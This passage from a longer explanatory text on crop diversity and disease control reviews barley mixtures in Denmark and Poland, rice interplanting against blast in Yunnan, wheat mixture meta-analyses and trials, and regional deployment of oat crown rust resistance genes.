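Denmark had allowed seed companies to sell spring barley mixtures since 1979, but farmers did not have to grow them. The plant pathologist L. Munk describes the official rules in a chapter of Wolfe's booklet. A mixture had to contain equal parts of at least four varieties from the national list. The varieties had to ripen together and include at least three different sources of mildew resistance. A committee approved each mixture. Winter barley mixtures became legal in 1987 and could contain three or four varieties.

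Welling, Lønbæk and colleagues (1983), in *Sortsblandinger af vår byg*, tested whether different sources of resistance mattered in a mixture. At two research stations in 1981 and 1982, they compared a mixture of four varieties that all had the same resistance with a mixture of four that had different kinds. They also grew each variety alone, and separated the plots with strips of oats, which barley mildew does not infect. At one station in July 1982, the varieties with different resistance had mildew on an average of 4.3% of the third leaf when grown alone and 0.7% in the mixture. The varieties with the same resistance had 1.4% alone and 1.7% in the mixture.

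The mixture of varieties with different resistance yielded 2 to 5% more than the average of its varieties. The other mixture gained about 1% without fungicide, which was not statistically significant. This is direct evidence for the benefit of functional diversity, because both mixtures had four varieties but only one had varieties that differed in their resistance to the fungus. Fungicide reduced the benefit of mixing, as it had in Wolfe's trials, and increased leaf spots caused by other fungi.

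Between 1979 and 1991 the Danish agricultural advisory service ran more than 230 trials of spring barley mixtures. Without fungicide, the mixtures yielded on average 3% more than the mean of their varieties, with yearly gains ranging from 1 to 7%. The mixtures had less mildew than pure stands in bad years and the same amount when there was little of it. The yield gain is small, but it costs the farmer very little.

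These gains are measured against the average of the pure stands, but farmers may care more about how a mixture compares with the best one. Welling and colleagues expected that one variety in a mixture, grown alone, would probably outyield the mixture, and in their shared-resistance trial the variety Lami did so at both stations. But farmers have to choose their seed before they know which variety will do best that year. Munk reports that in the Danish national trials, the yields of mixtures also varied less from year to year than those of the best single variety. The trial organizers thought well enough of mixtures to use one as the standard of comparison from 1983 on, updating its varieties as better ones appeared.

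Despite these results, mixtures covered only 6 to 15% of Denmark's spring barley area between 1980 and 1997, judging by sales of certified seed. Farmers who blended their own may have added 2 or 3 percentage points. The area had fallen to 62,000 hectares by 1996. Munk attributes the decline partly to the spread of malting barley, which Danish farmers grew only as single varieties. The yield gain from mixing had also shrunk, probably because *mlo* and some other resistance genes were still protecting pure stands from mildew.

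Denmark's approved mixtures also came to resemble one another, which a rule requiring diversity within each mixture does not prevent. The country had 49 approved spring barley mixtures for 1997, compared with six in 1981, but 71% of them contained the variety Lamba, and three quarters had a variety with *mlo*.

### Poland and Britain

Poland introduced barley mixtures widely in the 1990s. In Wolfe's booklet, E. Gacek of the national variety testing center puts their area at 80,000 to 90,000 hectares. Most were spring barley for animal feed, so their malting quality did not have to match. The center recommended eight feed mixtures, two spring malting mixtures and three winter barley mixtures. It tested candidate mixtures in small plots at three or four sites for three years, alongside their component varieties grown alone. Seed growers then multiplied the chosen varieties separately and mixed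 them only in the final year, which kept the proportions under control.

The center recommended mixtures for the whole country and told farmers to grow them like any other barley. It emphasized yield and lodging (when the stems fall over) as well as mildew. In later Polish trials of five spring barley varieties, grown without fungicide at two sites, mixtures again had less mildew than pure stands. Polish farmers were already used to growing mixed grain, and they planted more mixtures of cereal species than of barley varieties.

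British researchers supplied much of the theory behind the East German program, but Britain did not adopt its own national scheme. Advisers instead gave farmers tables that grouped cereal varieties by their reactions to current races of barley mildew and yellow rust, so that farmers could choose varieties with different resistance. British growers also relied heavily on triazole fungicides, and Wolfe and Barrett (1986), in *Response of Plant Pathogens to Fungicides*, use the resulting barley mildew population as an example of how fungicide resistance and virulence interact.

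Wolfe looked for ways to use fungicides without losing the benefits of diversity. In one trial, he treated all, a third or none of the seed of a three-variety mixture with the fungicide ethirimol. Treated and untreated plants of the same variety present different obstacles to mildew, so the partly treated mixture had in effect six components instead of three. It yielded 4.98 tonnes per hectare, compared with 5.15 for the fully treated mixture and 4.85 for the untreated one. The partly treated mixture's yield did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the trial showed a possible saving on fungicide more clearly than a gain in yield.

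He also proposed a four-year rotation in which farmers would sow a mixture of three of four varieties each year and treat the seed of one of them. Each variety would receive fungicide in the last of its three consecutive years in the mixture, when mildew would have had the most time to adapt to it. Skadow and Zimmermann thought East Germany had most of what such a system needed, though they did not know how to fit the selective seed treatment into industrial seed blending.

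Newton and Thomas of the Scottish Crop Research Institute (SCRI) tested mixtures of barleys with partial resistance in trials from 1988 to 1990. They reported in *The effect of specific and non-specific resistance in mixtures of barley* that these mixtures also yielded more than the average of their varieties. Adding fungicide raised the yield of some mixtures and lowered that of others. SCRI later reported that mixtures often gain more yield than disease control can explain. One possible reason is that varieties with different growth habits compete less with each other for light, water and nutrients than identical plants do.

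### Barley mixtures in 2025 and 2026

No country has since come close to the share that mixtures had in East Germany. Barley mixtures were still a minority practice in Western Europe in 2025 and 2026. Their exact area is uncertain because seed sales figures don't include the blends that farmers make themselves.

Powdery mildew is also a weaker reason to mix spring barley than it was in 1980, because many modern varieties carry *mlo*. If every variety in a mixture resists mildew, mixing them can add little protection against it. Recent work has turned to other diseases, such as rhynchosporium in the Dundee trials described earlier.

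## Rice variety mixtures against blast in Yunnan

Farmers in Yunnan, a mountainous province in southwestern China, grew two kinds of rice in the same field to control blast, the fungal disease that Japanese breeders fought with multilines. They harvested and sold the two kinds separately, whereas farmers who sow a mixture of barley varieties harvest mixed grain.

Blast does the most harm when it infects the panicle, the branched head that carries the grain. The spores travel by air, and Yunnan's cool, wet weather suits the fungus. According to *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001), blast caused an average of 58% of the province's rice disease losses between 1971 and 1992.

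### Tall sticky rice among short hybrids

Chinese families serve dishes made with glutinous (sticky) rice at festivals, and in the late 1990s it sold for about twice the price of hybrid rice. Yunnan's glutinous varieties were landraces (traditional local varieties) that were very susceptible to blast, which took about a third of the crop. *Genetic diversity for sustainable rice blast management in China*, a 2009 doctoral thesis, reports that growers had to spray fungicide three to eight times a season. The plants were also tall and weak-stemmed, so wind and rain often flattened them.

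Farmers therefore gave most of their land to hybrid rice. The hybrids were 35 to 40 cm shorter, yielded more and resisted most of the local blast.

In 1997 Zhu Youyong of Yunnan Agricultural University and scientists from the International Rice Research Institute began testing ways to grow hybrid and glutinous rice together. They first suggested sowing mixed seed, which the farmers disliked. They then planted different varieties in neighboring plots of about 670 square meters, but blast was still severe in the susceptible plots. In another village in the same county, farmers changed the plan and planted one row of glutinous rice after every four rows of hybrid. Blast dropped sharply, which fits the earlier findings on genotype unit area, since a row is a much smaller unit than a plot. A few local farmers had been interplanting the two kinds since about 1983, but without a regular pattern.

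In the design that spread, farmers kept the hybrid at its usual row spacing and added a glutinous row after every four hybrid rows, so a field had as many hybrid plants as before. Some farmers later added a glutinous row after every six instead, which reduced the glutinous rows from one in five to one in seven.

The method relied on hand labor. Transplanting the seedlings by hand let farmers put each variety where they wanted it. The glutinous rice ripened about two weeks after the hybrid, so they harvested the two separately by hand and kept the valuable grain pure, whereas a combine harvester would have cut both at once.

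### The trials of 1998 and 1999

In 1998 farmers planted mixtures in all the rice fields of five townships in Shiping County, covering 812 hectares. In 1999 they did so in ten townships of Shiping and Jianshui counties, covering 3,342 hectares. Zhu et al. reported the results in *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (*Nature*, 2000). The four mixtures paired each of two glutinous varieties, Huangkenuo and Zinuo, with each of two hybrids, Shanyou 63 and Shanyou 22.

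The researchers also used pure stands for comparison. Mundt, who took part in the project, describes one replicate of these controls in each township. The fuller account in the IRRI volume describes three survey fields per township, each divided into three plots, one each for the local mixture, the glutinous variety and the hybrid. The plots measured 100 to 450 square meters. Each combination of varieties had three to five survey fields per county and season. The researchers scored blast as the percentage of panicle branches that had died.

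| Mixture compared with pure stand | Glutinous rice | Hybrid rice |
|---|---|---|
| Panicle blast, 1998 | 94 to 99% less severe | 1 to 25% less severe |
| Panicle blast, 1999 | About the same reduction as in 1998 | 59% less severe on average |
| Yield per plant, both years | 89% higher | About the same |

Over the two years, blast on the glutinous rice was on average 94% less severe in the mixtures. It killed about 20% of the panicle branches in pure stands and about 1% in mixtures. The hybrids had little blast even when grown alone, so although mixing reduced it by 59% in 1999, this saved little grain.

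Farmers sprayed the mixed fields once against panicle blast in 1998 and not at all in 1999. The glutinous pure stands still had severe blast in 1999, so the mixtures' success without fungicide wasn't due to a season unfavorable to the fungus. The researchers cautioned that farmers might still have to spray in some years.

### What the 89% measures

The 89% yield gain applies to the glutinous plants, which made up a small part of the field. Total grain yield rose by much less. The four mixtures produced 826 to 917 kg per hectare more than the hybrid grown alone, a gain of roughly a tenth.

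Zhu et al. also calculated that a farmer would need 1.18 hectares of pure stands to grow the same amounts of hybrid and glutinous rice as one hectare of the mixture. Agronomists call this figure the land equivalent ratio. Since the hybrid yielded about as much in the mixture as alone, roughly one hectare would go to hybrid rice and 0.18 to glutinous rice.

A hectare of mixture therefore produced about 18% as much glutinous rice as a hectare of glutinous rice alone. This agrees with the 89% increase in yield per plant if the glutinous rice grew at about a tenth of its pure-stand density, because a tenth of the plants, each yielding 1.89 times as much, would give 19% of the pure-stand crop. The farmer gave up almost no hybrid rice to get this extra crop.

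Some reports are less favorable. Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Feet of clay* (2007) puts the total yield of the mixture at about 90% of that of a pure hybrid crop, with a net benefit of $72 a hectare from lower fungicide costs and the higher price of the landrace. The yield figure conflicts with the measurements from the survey plots. It may describe fields where glutinous rows replaced hybrid rows, which would reduce the hybrid harvest.

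### Why blast declined

Dilution could account for most of the reduction on the glutinous rice. Leonard's formula predicts that if a fifth of the plants are susceptible, they should have 4% as much disease after two cycles as they would in a pure stand. The actual figure was about 6%. The benefit should be somewhat smaller than predicted, because spores that fall along a row land on other glutinous plants.

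The hybrids also had less blast in mixtures, but dilution doesn't explain this because they grew at the same density as in pure stands. The glutinous rows may have intercepted some spores, and induced resistance may also have helped. Mundt reports that the glutinous varieties and the hybrids were susceptible to different sets of blast races. Many spores reaching a hybrid leaf from a glutinous plant could not infect it, and such failed infections can induce resistance.

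Some early evidence supported this explanation. Berkelaar (2004), who summarized the *Nature* paper for agricultural development workers, quotes its preliminary finding that mixed fields had diverse blast strains with none dominant, while one or a few strains dominated the pure stands. A diverse population is what one would expect if the two kinds of rice supported different races, but it doesn't establish how much induced resistance contributed. Later research in Yunnan's Yuanyang rice terraces found that local blast strains specialize on either indica or japonica, the two main subspecies of rice.

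The tall glutinous plants may also have stayed drier in the mixtures, and blast spores need moisture to infect a plant. In a pure glutinous stand the panicles crowd together at one height, whereas in a mixture they stand well above the hybrids, where air moves more freely. In *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2005) found that the air around the glutinous panicles was saturated at eight in the morning on about 2 days in mixtures, compared with about 20 in pure stands. Dew also covered less than half as much of the plants' surface. Panicle blast fell by more than 90% on the glutinous varieties and by 30 to 40% on the hybrid.

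These measurements make drier air a plausible contributor, but the tall plants in the mixture also had fewer susceptible neighbors, so the study could not separate the two effects. A better test would mix a susceptible and a resistant variety of the same height. If drying is important, this mixture should control panicle blast less well than the Yunnan mixtures did.

Better light is more likely to have raised yields than to have reduced disease. The taller glutinous plants could catch sunlight above the hybrids, and Zhu et al. suggested that this might explain part of the 89% yield gain. The 2009 thesis tested the related idea that the two kinds of rice use resources differently enough to produce more together than apart. In a field experiment at Gejiu, this effect was marginal and hardly raised the land's productivity. The thesis found that the hybrids gave the glutinous plants important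 support, which kept them from falling over.

Results from a dry year in Sichuan, the province to the north, are further evidence that the yield gain didn't come only from blast control. Rice Today, IRRI's magazine, reports that Sichuan tested the mixtures on more than 3,000 hectares in 2001, when drought kept blast low even on susceptible plants. The mixtures still yielded 0.5 to 1 tonne per hectare more than hybrid rice alone. Glutinous rice in pure stands fell over after a rainstorm, but the interplanted rice did not.

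### What the design could not test

The mixture had more plants per hectare than the pure hybrid plots because glutinous rows were added to a full stand of hybrids. Some of the extra yield may therefore have come from closer planting. Pure hybrid plots with extra rows of hybrid would have tested this. The added rows matter less to the blast comparison, since crowding would normally keep plants wetter, which favours blast.

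The trials also had no random mixture for comparison, because it would have been impractical. Mundt cites other studies in which rice mixtures controlled blast somewhat better when the varieties grew in the same hill (the small clump of seedlings that farmers transplant together) than when each hill or row held a single variety. Row planting probably controls blast a little less well than random mixing, but it reduced the disease by 94% in these trials, so random mixing could have added little.

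The study used few pure plots, partly to limit interference between plots. The reduction in blast on the glutinous rice was consistent across variety pairs, counties and years. The pure plots still adjoined the mixtures in the same fields, so the results may slightly understate the benefit of mixing.

A more serious limitation is that every survey field lay within a district full of mixtures. Zhu et al. concluded that crop diversity can control disease very effectively over a large area, and their results support this. But they had no comparable district of pure stands and no isolated small fields of mixture, so they could not measure how much the large planting area added to disease control. The 94% reduction in blast might have been nearly as high in a single mixed field.

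The four mixtures also relied on closely related hybrids. Shanyou 63 and Shanyou 22 have the same mother line, Zhenshan 97, so they may share some resistance. Most of the plants in every field would be susceptible to a blast race that could overcome both, and the glutinous rows would lose their protection too. The project team screened 208 varieties for differences in resistance and put 20 new ones into trials so that the fungus would not encounter the same combinations everywhere. Berkelaar notes that some combinations the researchers tested did not control blast.

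The effect does not seem to depend on Yunnan's particular varieties. Louis-Marie Raboin and colleagues reported in 2012 that mixing a susceptible and a resistant variety also reduced blast in Madagascar's highlands, where farmers grow upland rice on rain-fed fields without standing water. Upland rice often suffers badly from blast, and many of its growers can't afford fungicide. The Madagascar trials were much smaller than those in Yunnan, so they tested the effect of mixing varieties but not its use across a district.

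### Farmers' gains and the spread of the method

In July 2000, I. M. Revilla and colleagues interviewed 104 farmers who had adopted row planting and 30 who had not, in a survey published in the volume by Mew and colleagues. In 1999 the adopters sprayed once on average and spent $10.50 a hectare on pesticides, while the others sprayed three times and spent $42.92. Separate planting and harvesting took the adopters about 17 extra days of work per hectare, worth $39. Their net return was still $320 a hectare higher.

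Some of that difference probably existed before adoption. The adopters had spent only about $19 a hectare on pesticides in 1996, so they saved about $8, not $32. Their net return rose by $162 over the same period. The survey also found that they harvested 7% more rice than non-adopters, but this figure appears to add together hybrid and glutinous yields that the non-adopters got from separate plots.

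As farmers grew more glutinous rice, the price adopters received for it fell from $487 a tonne in 1996 to $346 in 1999. Revilla and colleagues estimated that if glutinous rice eventually sold for no more than hybrid rice, the gain from the method would shrink to about $142 a hectare.

The area planted with mixtures grew quickly. Mundt gives 25,000 hectares for 2000, while the project team's chapter gives 42,500 hectares in 40 counties. Mundt and Rice Today put the 2001 area at 100,000 hectares in Yunnan, and Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog reports more than 200,000 for 2002. A target of 200,000 hectares represented about a quarter of the province's rice land.

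Officials promoted the mixtures heavily. The project team won over county leaders, then trained technicians, who taught farmers. Local television showed clips about the method during commercial breaks in popular programs. In 2000, one prefecture alone held 286 courses for more than 25,000 farmers. The 2009 thesis found that the main factors in whether farmers adopted the mixtures were their contact with extension workers (government farm advisers) and their view of the mixtures. The rapid spread is therefore evidence of a good campaign as well as a useful method.

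According to Rice Today, farmers also began to plant 26 other traditional varieties between the hybrid rows, with equally good results. All were of high quality and susceptible to blast. A United Nations University summary describes a revival of aromatic varieties that would suffer badly in pure stands. Unlike the Japanese multilines, the method needed no new breeding, so farmers could bring back an old variety as soon as they had seed.

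Yunnan researchers then extended the idea to mixtures of different crops. *Crop diversity for yield increase* (2009) reports trials of tobacco, maize, sugarcane, potato, wheat and broad bean on 15,302 hectares in ten of the province's counties, with land equivalent ratios between 1.31 and 1.84. These are much higher than the 1.18 for the rice mixtures, but the 2009 paper's trials included relay cropping, in which farmers plant one crop before harvesting another, so the two share the land for only part of the season.

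The United Nations' *Method 1 Intercropping of two rice varieties* still presents the method as a way to control blast without pesticides. *Genetic diversity*, from the French agricultural research institute INRAE, links lasting resistance to the diversity of the Yuanyang terraces, where farmers still grow almost 200 types of rice. But these terraces are an old local system, not a product of the row-planting campaign, and the area now under row mixtures in Yunnan is uncertain. Rural wages in China have risen a great deal since 2001 and more farmers use combines, so it is harder to justify transplanting and harvesting a field twice.

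## Wheat variety mixtures on working farms and the average result of trials

Yunnan's farmers could keep their two kinds of rice apart because they planted and harvested them by hand. Most wheat growers use a seed drill and a combine harvester, so they sow blended seed and sell mixed grain. On average they can expect a small gain in yield, but a given mixture may do much better or much worse in any one year.

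Researchers measure the gain by growing a mixture and its varieties side by side. The relative mixing effect is

relative mixing effect = (mixture yield − expected yield) / expected yield

where the expected yield is the average of the pure-stand yields, weighted by each variety's share of the seed. Suppose two varieties yield 8.0 and 7.0 tonnes per hectare in pure stands, and an even mixture of them yields 7.7. The expected yield is 7.5, so the relative mixing effect is +2.7%. The mixture still yields 3.75% less than the better variety. A farmer who would have sown that variety loses 0.3 tonnes by mixing, and one who would have sown the other gains 0.7.

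### The average gain

Kiær, Skovgaard and Østergård (2009), in *Grain yield increase in cereal variety mixtures*, combined the results of many separate trials in a meta-analysis. Across 246 cases of wheat and barley mixtures, they estimated an average yield gain of at least 2.7%. Borg, Kiaer and colleagues (2018), in *Unfolding the potential of wheat cultivar mixtures*, did a meta-analysis of wheat alone. In the same year, Reiss and Drinkwater published a broader analysis of food crops, which the European Commission's *Single-Impact Fiche* summarizes.

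| Meta-analysis | Crops | Published studies used | Average relative mixing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiær and colleagues | Wheat and barley | 26 | At least +2.7% |
| Borg and colleagues | Wheat | 32 | +3.5% |
| Reiss and Drinkwater | Many food crops, but not rice | 91 | +2.2% |

On a field that would otherwise yield 7.5 tonnes per hectare, these averages amount to 165 to 260 kg of extra grain per hectare. The three estimates agree well, but they probably share many of the same trials. Analyses that include rice give a higher average, nearly 4%, because rice gains more from mixing than any other major crop.

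Much of the gain from mixing wheat varieties depends on disease. Borg and colleagues found an average gain of 6.2% where disease pressure was high, with each additional variety adding about 3.2 percentage points. Mixtures whose varieties differed in disease resistance outperformed those with similar resistance by 5.3%. Differences in the timing of growth gave a 3.3% gain, and differences in height had no effect. Mundt puts the usual gain at 1 to 5% where there is little disease.

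The overall average therefore depends partly on which trials researchers chose to run. Gains were highest in the 1980s and 1990s, when most studies of wheat mixtures were about disease. A farmer who sprays routinely, or whose varieties are already resistant, can expect a smaller gain. The gain also depends on the disease. Mixtures usually control septoria tritici blotch less well than they control the rusts, and Kristoffersen, Jørgensen and colleagues, in *Control of Septoria tritici blotch by winter wheat cultivar mixtures*, describe it as the disease that limits wheat yields most in much of Europe.

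Kiær and colleagues also found that gains were larger when the varieties differed more in disease resistance, in yield or in how well they suppressed weeds. The gain was statistically significant for winter wheat and spring barley but not for spring wheat or winter barley. Together, the factors they could extract from the published studies explained only a minority of the differences between mixtures.

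Small plots tend to understate disease control, so one might expect mixtures to show larger yield gains in larger plots. Mundt reports that they sometimes do, often for unknown reasons. Borg and colleagues found no effect of plot size across the wheat trials, but probably few of these trials used plots close to the size of a farm field.

### The spread of results and the missing trials

The cases that Kiær and colleagues pooled ranged from a 30% yield loss to a 100% gain. Some of this spread is probably chance, since yields differ between plots sown with the same seed, but poor combinations of varieties are also common. *From cultivar mixtures to allelic mixtures* reports on 197 durum wheat mixtures that gained 4% on average, although 43% of them yielded less than expected. In the 46 mixtures scored for Septoria tritici blotch, the disease was 17% less severe on average, but about a quarter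 of them had more of it than expected.

The same researchers found one stretch of the wheat genome where diversity was harmful. Plots with a mix of two versions of it yielded significantly less than plots whose plants all carried the same version. Breeders and farmers can't see such differences in the field, which may help explain why the outcome of a mixture is so hard to predict.

*Cultivar Mixture Cropping Increased Water Use Efficiency in Winter Wheat* reports a higher success rate. Over four seasons, well over 80% of the mixtures yielded more than the average of their pure stands, and without irrigation about 90% did. The varieties differed in height, head shape and number of side shoots.

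A more serious worry is that researchers may publish trials of successful mixtures more readily than trials of failed ones, which would make the averages too high. Kiær and colleagues used only peer-reviewed papers. According to the European Commission, they also dropped a few studies that had reported only selected results. Nearly 200 studies did not qualify, for various reasons.

By a rough calculation that counts every case equally, it would take 246 unpublished cases with no gain to halve the average gain of 2.7%. Reducing it to zero would take unpublished losses, for example 332 cases with an average loss of 2%. Failure to publish could easily have inflated the average, but it is less likely to have created the whole gain.

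Analysts often look for signs of unpublished results by checking whether less precise trials report larger gains. This is difficult for mixtures because very few of Reiss and Drinkwater's 91 papers reported how much their results varied. Reiss and Drinkwater therefore had to weight every observation equally, so a trial with a few small plots counted as much as a more precise one. Official testing programs are less exposed to selective publication, and the Danish advisory service's barley trials, described earlier, gave an average gain of 3%.

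### Wheat blast in Bangladesh

One recent trial shows how small the average effect can be and why a mixture may still be useful. Wheat blast, caused by a form of the fungus that attacks rice, mainly infects the head, which turns pale and may produce no grain. The disease can destroy more than 80% of a crop. In 2016 it appeared on 15,000 hectares in Bangladesh, its first outbreak outside South America. The country released a resistant variety, BARI Gom 33, the next year, but there was not enough seed for everyone. *Mix and manage* tested whether farmers could stretch the supply by blending it with seed they already had.

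A trial at Jashore ran for three seasons, from December 2018 to April 2021, with three wheat varieties. BARI Gom 26 is very susceptible to blast, BARI Gom 30 is moderately susceptible and BARI Gom 33 is resistant. The trial included seven mixtures. Six combined two of the varieties in proportions of 67:33 or 33:67, and the seventh had equal parts of all three. Each mixture and pure stand had five plots with fungicide and five without. The plots were small, with ten rows 1.8 meters long.

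To make sure that blast would be severe, the researchers surrounded each set of plots with rows of BARI Gom 26 and sprayed those rows with spores every week for six weeks. They also used sprinklers to keep the crop damp for 40 days. By the last scoring, every head of unsprayed BARI Gom 26 had blast, compared with 2% of the heads of BARI Gom 33.

Without fungicide, the three-year average yields of the pure stands were 1,357 kg per hectare for BARI Gom 26, 2,155 for BARI Gom 30 and 2,822 for BARI Gom 33. The table compares the yields of four of the mixtures with those expected from these averages.

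| Mixture | Expected yield (kg per hectare) | Measured yield (kg per hectare) | Relative mixing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% BARI Gom 30, 67% BARI Gom 33 | 2,602 | 2,630 | +1.1% |
| 67% BARI Gom 30, 33% BARI Gom 33 | 2,375 | 2,497 | +5.1% |
| 67% BARI Gom 26, 33% BARI Gom 33 | 1,840 | 1,890 | +2.7% |
| 67% BARI Gom 26, 33% BARI Gom 30 | 1,620 | 1,662 | +2.6% |

Across all seven mixtures, the average effect was +2% without fungicide and +1% with it. Results in single years ranged from +27% to −24%. Both extremes came from blends of BARI Gom 26 and BARI Gom 30, in different proportions and different years. The blend that gained 27% in the first season gained only 2.6% over all three. A single season could therefore have suggested either a large gain or a large loss from mixing these two varieties.

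Mixing reduced blast more than it raised yield. In the blend with 67% BARI Gom 33, 25% fewer heads were infected than expected, and an index combining the number of infected heads with the damage to each was 77% lower than expected. But two thirds of the plants in that blend were almost free of blast anyway, so there was little disease to prevent. Mixing tended to worsen *Bipolaris* leaf blight, which affected up to 31% more leaf area than expected. The researchers suspected that their method had weakened the effect of mixing, because frequent spraying and misting distributed spores evenly over the plots, whereas in a farmer's field the disease would have to spread from plant to plant.

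When resistant seed is scarce, this result is more useful than an average of +2% suggests. Neither blend of BARI Gom 30 and BARI Gom 33 differed significantly in yield from BARI Gom 33 alone. A farmer with enough seed of the resistant BARI Gom 33 for only a third of the land could therefore blend it with BARI Gom 30 and harvest about 16% more than from BARI Gom 30 alone. Millers in Bangladesh commonly mix wheat varieties, so the blend should not be hard to sell. The researchers still recommended growing BARI Gom 33 alone wherever farmers could get enough seed. Fungicide was a weaker option in this trial, since sprayed plots of BARI Gom 26 yielded 45% less than sprayed plots of BARI Gom 33.

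### Steadier yields

In most places, no variety is as clearly superior as BARI Gom 33 was under heavy blast, and farmers have to sow before they know how the season will turn out. Suppose each of the two varieties in the first example yields more in some years, with the better one always yielding 8.0 tonnes, the other 7.0 and the mixture 7.7. A farmer who picks the better variety with probability p harvests 7 + p tonnes on average, so the mixture yields more for anyone who picks the better variety less than 70% of the time. The mixture also gives the same harvest every year, which matters to a farmer with loans to repay.

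Yield stability is how little the yield varies between years or places. Even if the varieties don't affect one another, a mixture will be steadier than its parts because a bad year for one may be a good year for another. If the yields of two varieties varied independently and by the same amount, an even mixture would vary 29% less than either. But varieties in the same field share the same weather, so their yields tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.8 between varieties, mixing two would reduce the variation by only 5%, and mixing eight by 9%. A mixture can be steadier than this when other plants make up for those damaged by disease or cold.

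In most trials, mixtures yielded more steadily than pure stands. Reiss and Drinkwater found that mixtures were generally steadier over time but not from place to place. The Elm Farm Research Centre's *Organic Cereal Variety and Variety Mixture Trials* (2004) covers four years of trials on organic farms in southern and eastern England, in which yields and grain quality varied less in mixtures than in pure stands for every cereal except winter oats. *Increased yield stability of field-grown winter barley (Hordeum vulgare L.) varietal mixtures* reports that two barley mixtures yielded about as much as their varieties grown alone, but more steadily, even though each contained a variety with very erratic yields.

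In French field trials, Vidal, Saint-Jean and colleagues tested whether more varieties make a better mixture (*Cultivar mixture effects on disease and yield remain despite diversity*, 2020). They grew between 72 and 90 wheat mixtures a year for three years, each with two, four or eight varieties. Going from two varieties to eight did not change the average yield or the average amount of disease, but it made both less variable. This conflicts with the meta-analyses, in which yield gains grew with the number of varieties. Under heavy disease, an extra variety may add a resistance that the others lack, but these trials included years with both heavy and moderate yellow rust, so disease pressure alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

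### Farmers who grow wheat mixtures

Farmers in the Pacific Northwest of the United States took up wheat mixtures without a national program like East Germany's. Around 2000, according to Mundt, mixtures covered 13% of Oregon's winter wheat area and 18% of Washington's area of common soft white winter wheat. Washington growers planted at least 16 different mixtures on a total of 106,000 hectares. Mundt reports that some large commercial growers cared more about steady yields than high ones because their finances were precarious.

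Local conditions made mixing easy. The weather turns hot and dry as the wheat ripens, so varieties that flower at different times are ready to harvest almost together, except at the highest elevations. Differences in flowering time may matter more in regions with summer rain. Buyers often did not separate wheat by variety, although some millers elsewhere have stricter requirements. Oregon's largest seed companies sold mixtures, and some growers added a new variety to their existing blend. In some areas farmers resowed their own mixed grain for three or four years without much change in the proportions of the varieties.

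Kansas farmers began mixing wheat varieties mainly to protect against cold. Jagger, a popular high-yielding wheat, did not survive hard winters well, so farmers blended it with a hardier, lower-yielding variety. *Cultivar Mixtures for the Simultaneous Management of Multiple Diseases* (Cox, Garrett and colleagues, 2004) reports that mixtures covered 7% of the state's wheat area in 2001, 11.5% in 2002 and 12.8% in 2003.

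Cox and colleagues then tested whether a blend could protect against two diseases. Jagger was susceptible to leaf rust but moderately resistant to tan spot, a leaf disease that survives on crop residue. A newer variety, 2145, was resistant to leaf rust but susceptible to tan spot. They grew the two in different proportions at two Kansas sites for two seasons. Each disease became less severe on the variety susceptible to it as that variety's share of the mixture fell, and in three of the four trials mixing reduced leaf rust more than tan spot. The mixtures mostly yielded the same as the weighted average of the two varieties, so farmers would have gained mainly from lower risk.

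Borg and colleagues wrote in 2018 that French farmers had made little use of wheat mixtures and that advisory services did not encourage them, partly because there were no general rules for choosing varieties. Government plans to reduce pesticide use have since increased interest in mixtures. Testing every combination is impractical, because 16 varieties can make 120 pairs, 1,820 mixtures of four and 12,870 mixtures of eight. But Vidal and colleagues found that a mixture's yield and disease depended strongly on how its varieties performed alone, and that differences in height or flowering date did no harm. A farmer can therefore start from ordinary variety trials, choose wheats that yield well and resist different diseases, and worry less about matching their height or flowering date.

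## Distributing resistance genes across regions and years

Gene deployment varies crop genetics between regions, farms or years instead of within a field. Each farmer can still sow and sell a uniform crop, but many people have to coordinate what they grow.

### Three zones for oat crown rust

Browning and three colleagues proposed the best-known regional plan in 1969. It relied on oat rusts in central North America having to migrate to survive, because they mostly die out in the north each winter and in Texas during the hot months between the spring harvest and the autumn sowing. Each spring, spores blow north along a corridor some 2,500 miles (4,000 km) long, from Mexico to the Canadian prairies, and each autumn spores blow back south. The group called this corridor the Puccinia Path, after the genus of the rust fungi.

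One proposal for controlling crown rust was to divide the corridor from Texas to the Canadian prairies into two or preferably three zones. The southern zone would lie below a line in central Texas, where the rust survives the winter. The middle zone would cover most of the Mississippi basin, and the northern zone would cover the Canadian prairies and the neighboring states. Breeders in each zone would use only the crown rust resistance genes assigned to it.

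If southern oats carry gene A and northern oats carry gene B, only rust that can overcome A multiplies in the south over the winter. Virulence to B gives it no advantage there and should stay rare, so gene B stops most of the spores that blow north in spring. The few that can overcome B multiply over the summer, but their descendants have to overcome gene A when they return to Texas. If 1% of the arriving spores can infect the northern crop, and the rust then multiplies at the fast rate crown rust reached in Iowa in late June, gene B delays the epidemic by about 12 days.

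A race that could overcome both genes would defeat this arrangement. Browning's group suspected that the fungus might overcome even three or four genes in each zone, so they asked for eight or ten, preferably in multilines like Iowa's. They had bred about 25 genes into oat lines, many of which no farmer had yet grown, and they wanted an agreement before breeders used up the genes.

E. S. McFadden, the breeder who transferred *Sr2* into bread wheat, had already suggested zones for oat stem rust in letters written in 1943. Other scientists objected that spores would blow over a zone, and most hoped to combine resistance to every race in one plant. Vanderplank later proposed adding resistance genes only at the end of the rust's route, which would have left southern farmers with little protection.

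Farmers had already created such zones by accident. After Victoria blight, American growers switched to oats with the stem rust gene *Pg-1*, while Canadians, who had not had the blight, kept *Pg-2*. Race 7 multiplied on the American crop and blew into Canada, where *Pg-2* stopped it. The American crop was not protected because the boundary was too far north, so the rust could spend both summer and winter on oats with the same gene. In Indiana, the wheat variety Vigo carried leaf rust resistance that wheats farther south lacked, and it escaped damage even in severe years. Neither case had a controlled comparison, but both fit the theory.

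### How far the zones got

*A North American System of Nomenclature for Puccinia coronata f. sp. avenae* (Chong, Leonard and Salmeron, 2000) described regional gene deployment as already in use. Canadian farmers grew oats with the crown rust resistance genes *Pc38* and *Pc39*, and farmers in the southern United States grew oats with *Pc58* and *Pc59*. The table gives the share of rust samples from 1995 that could overcome each gene.

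| Gene | Where farmers grew it | Texas and Oklahoma | Louisiana and Mississippi | Upper Midwest | Manitoba and eastern Saskatchewan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pc38* | Canada, some Midwestern varieties | 27% | 25% | 43% | 74% |
| *Pc39* | Canada, some Midwestern varieties | 27% | 12% | 31% | 76% |
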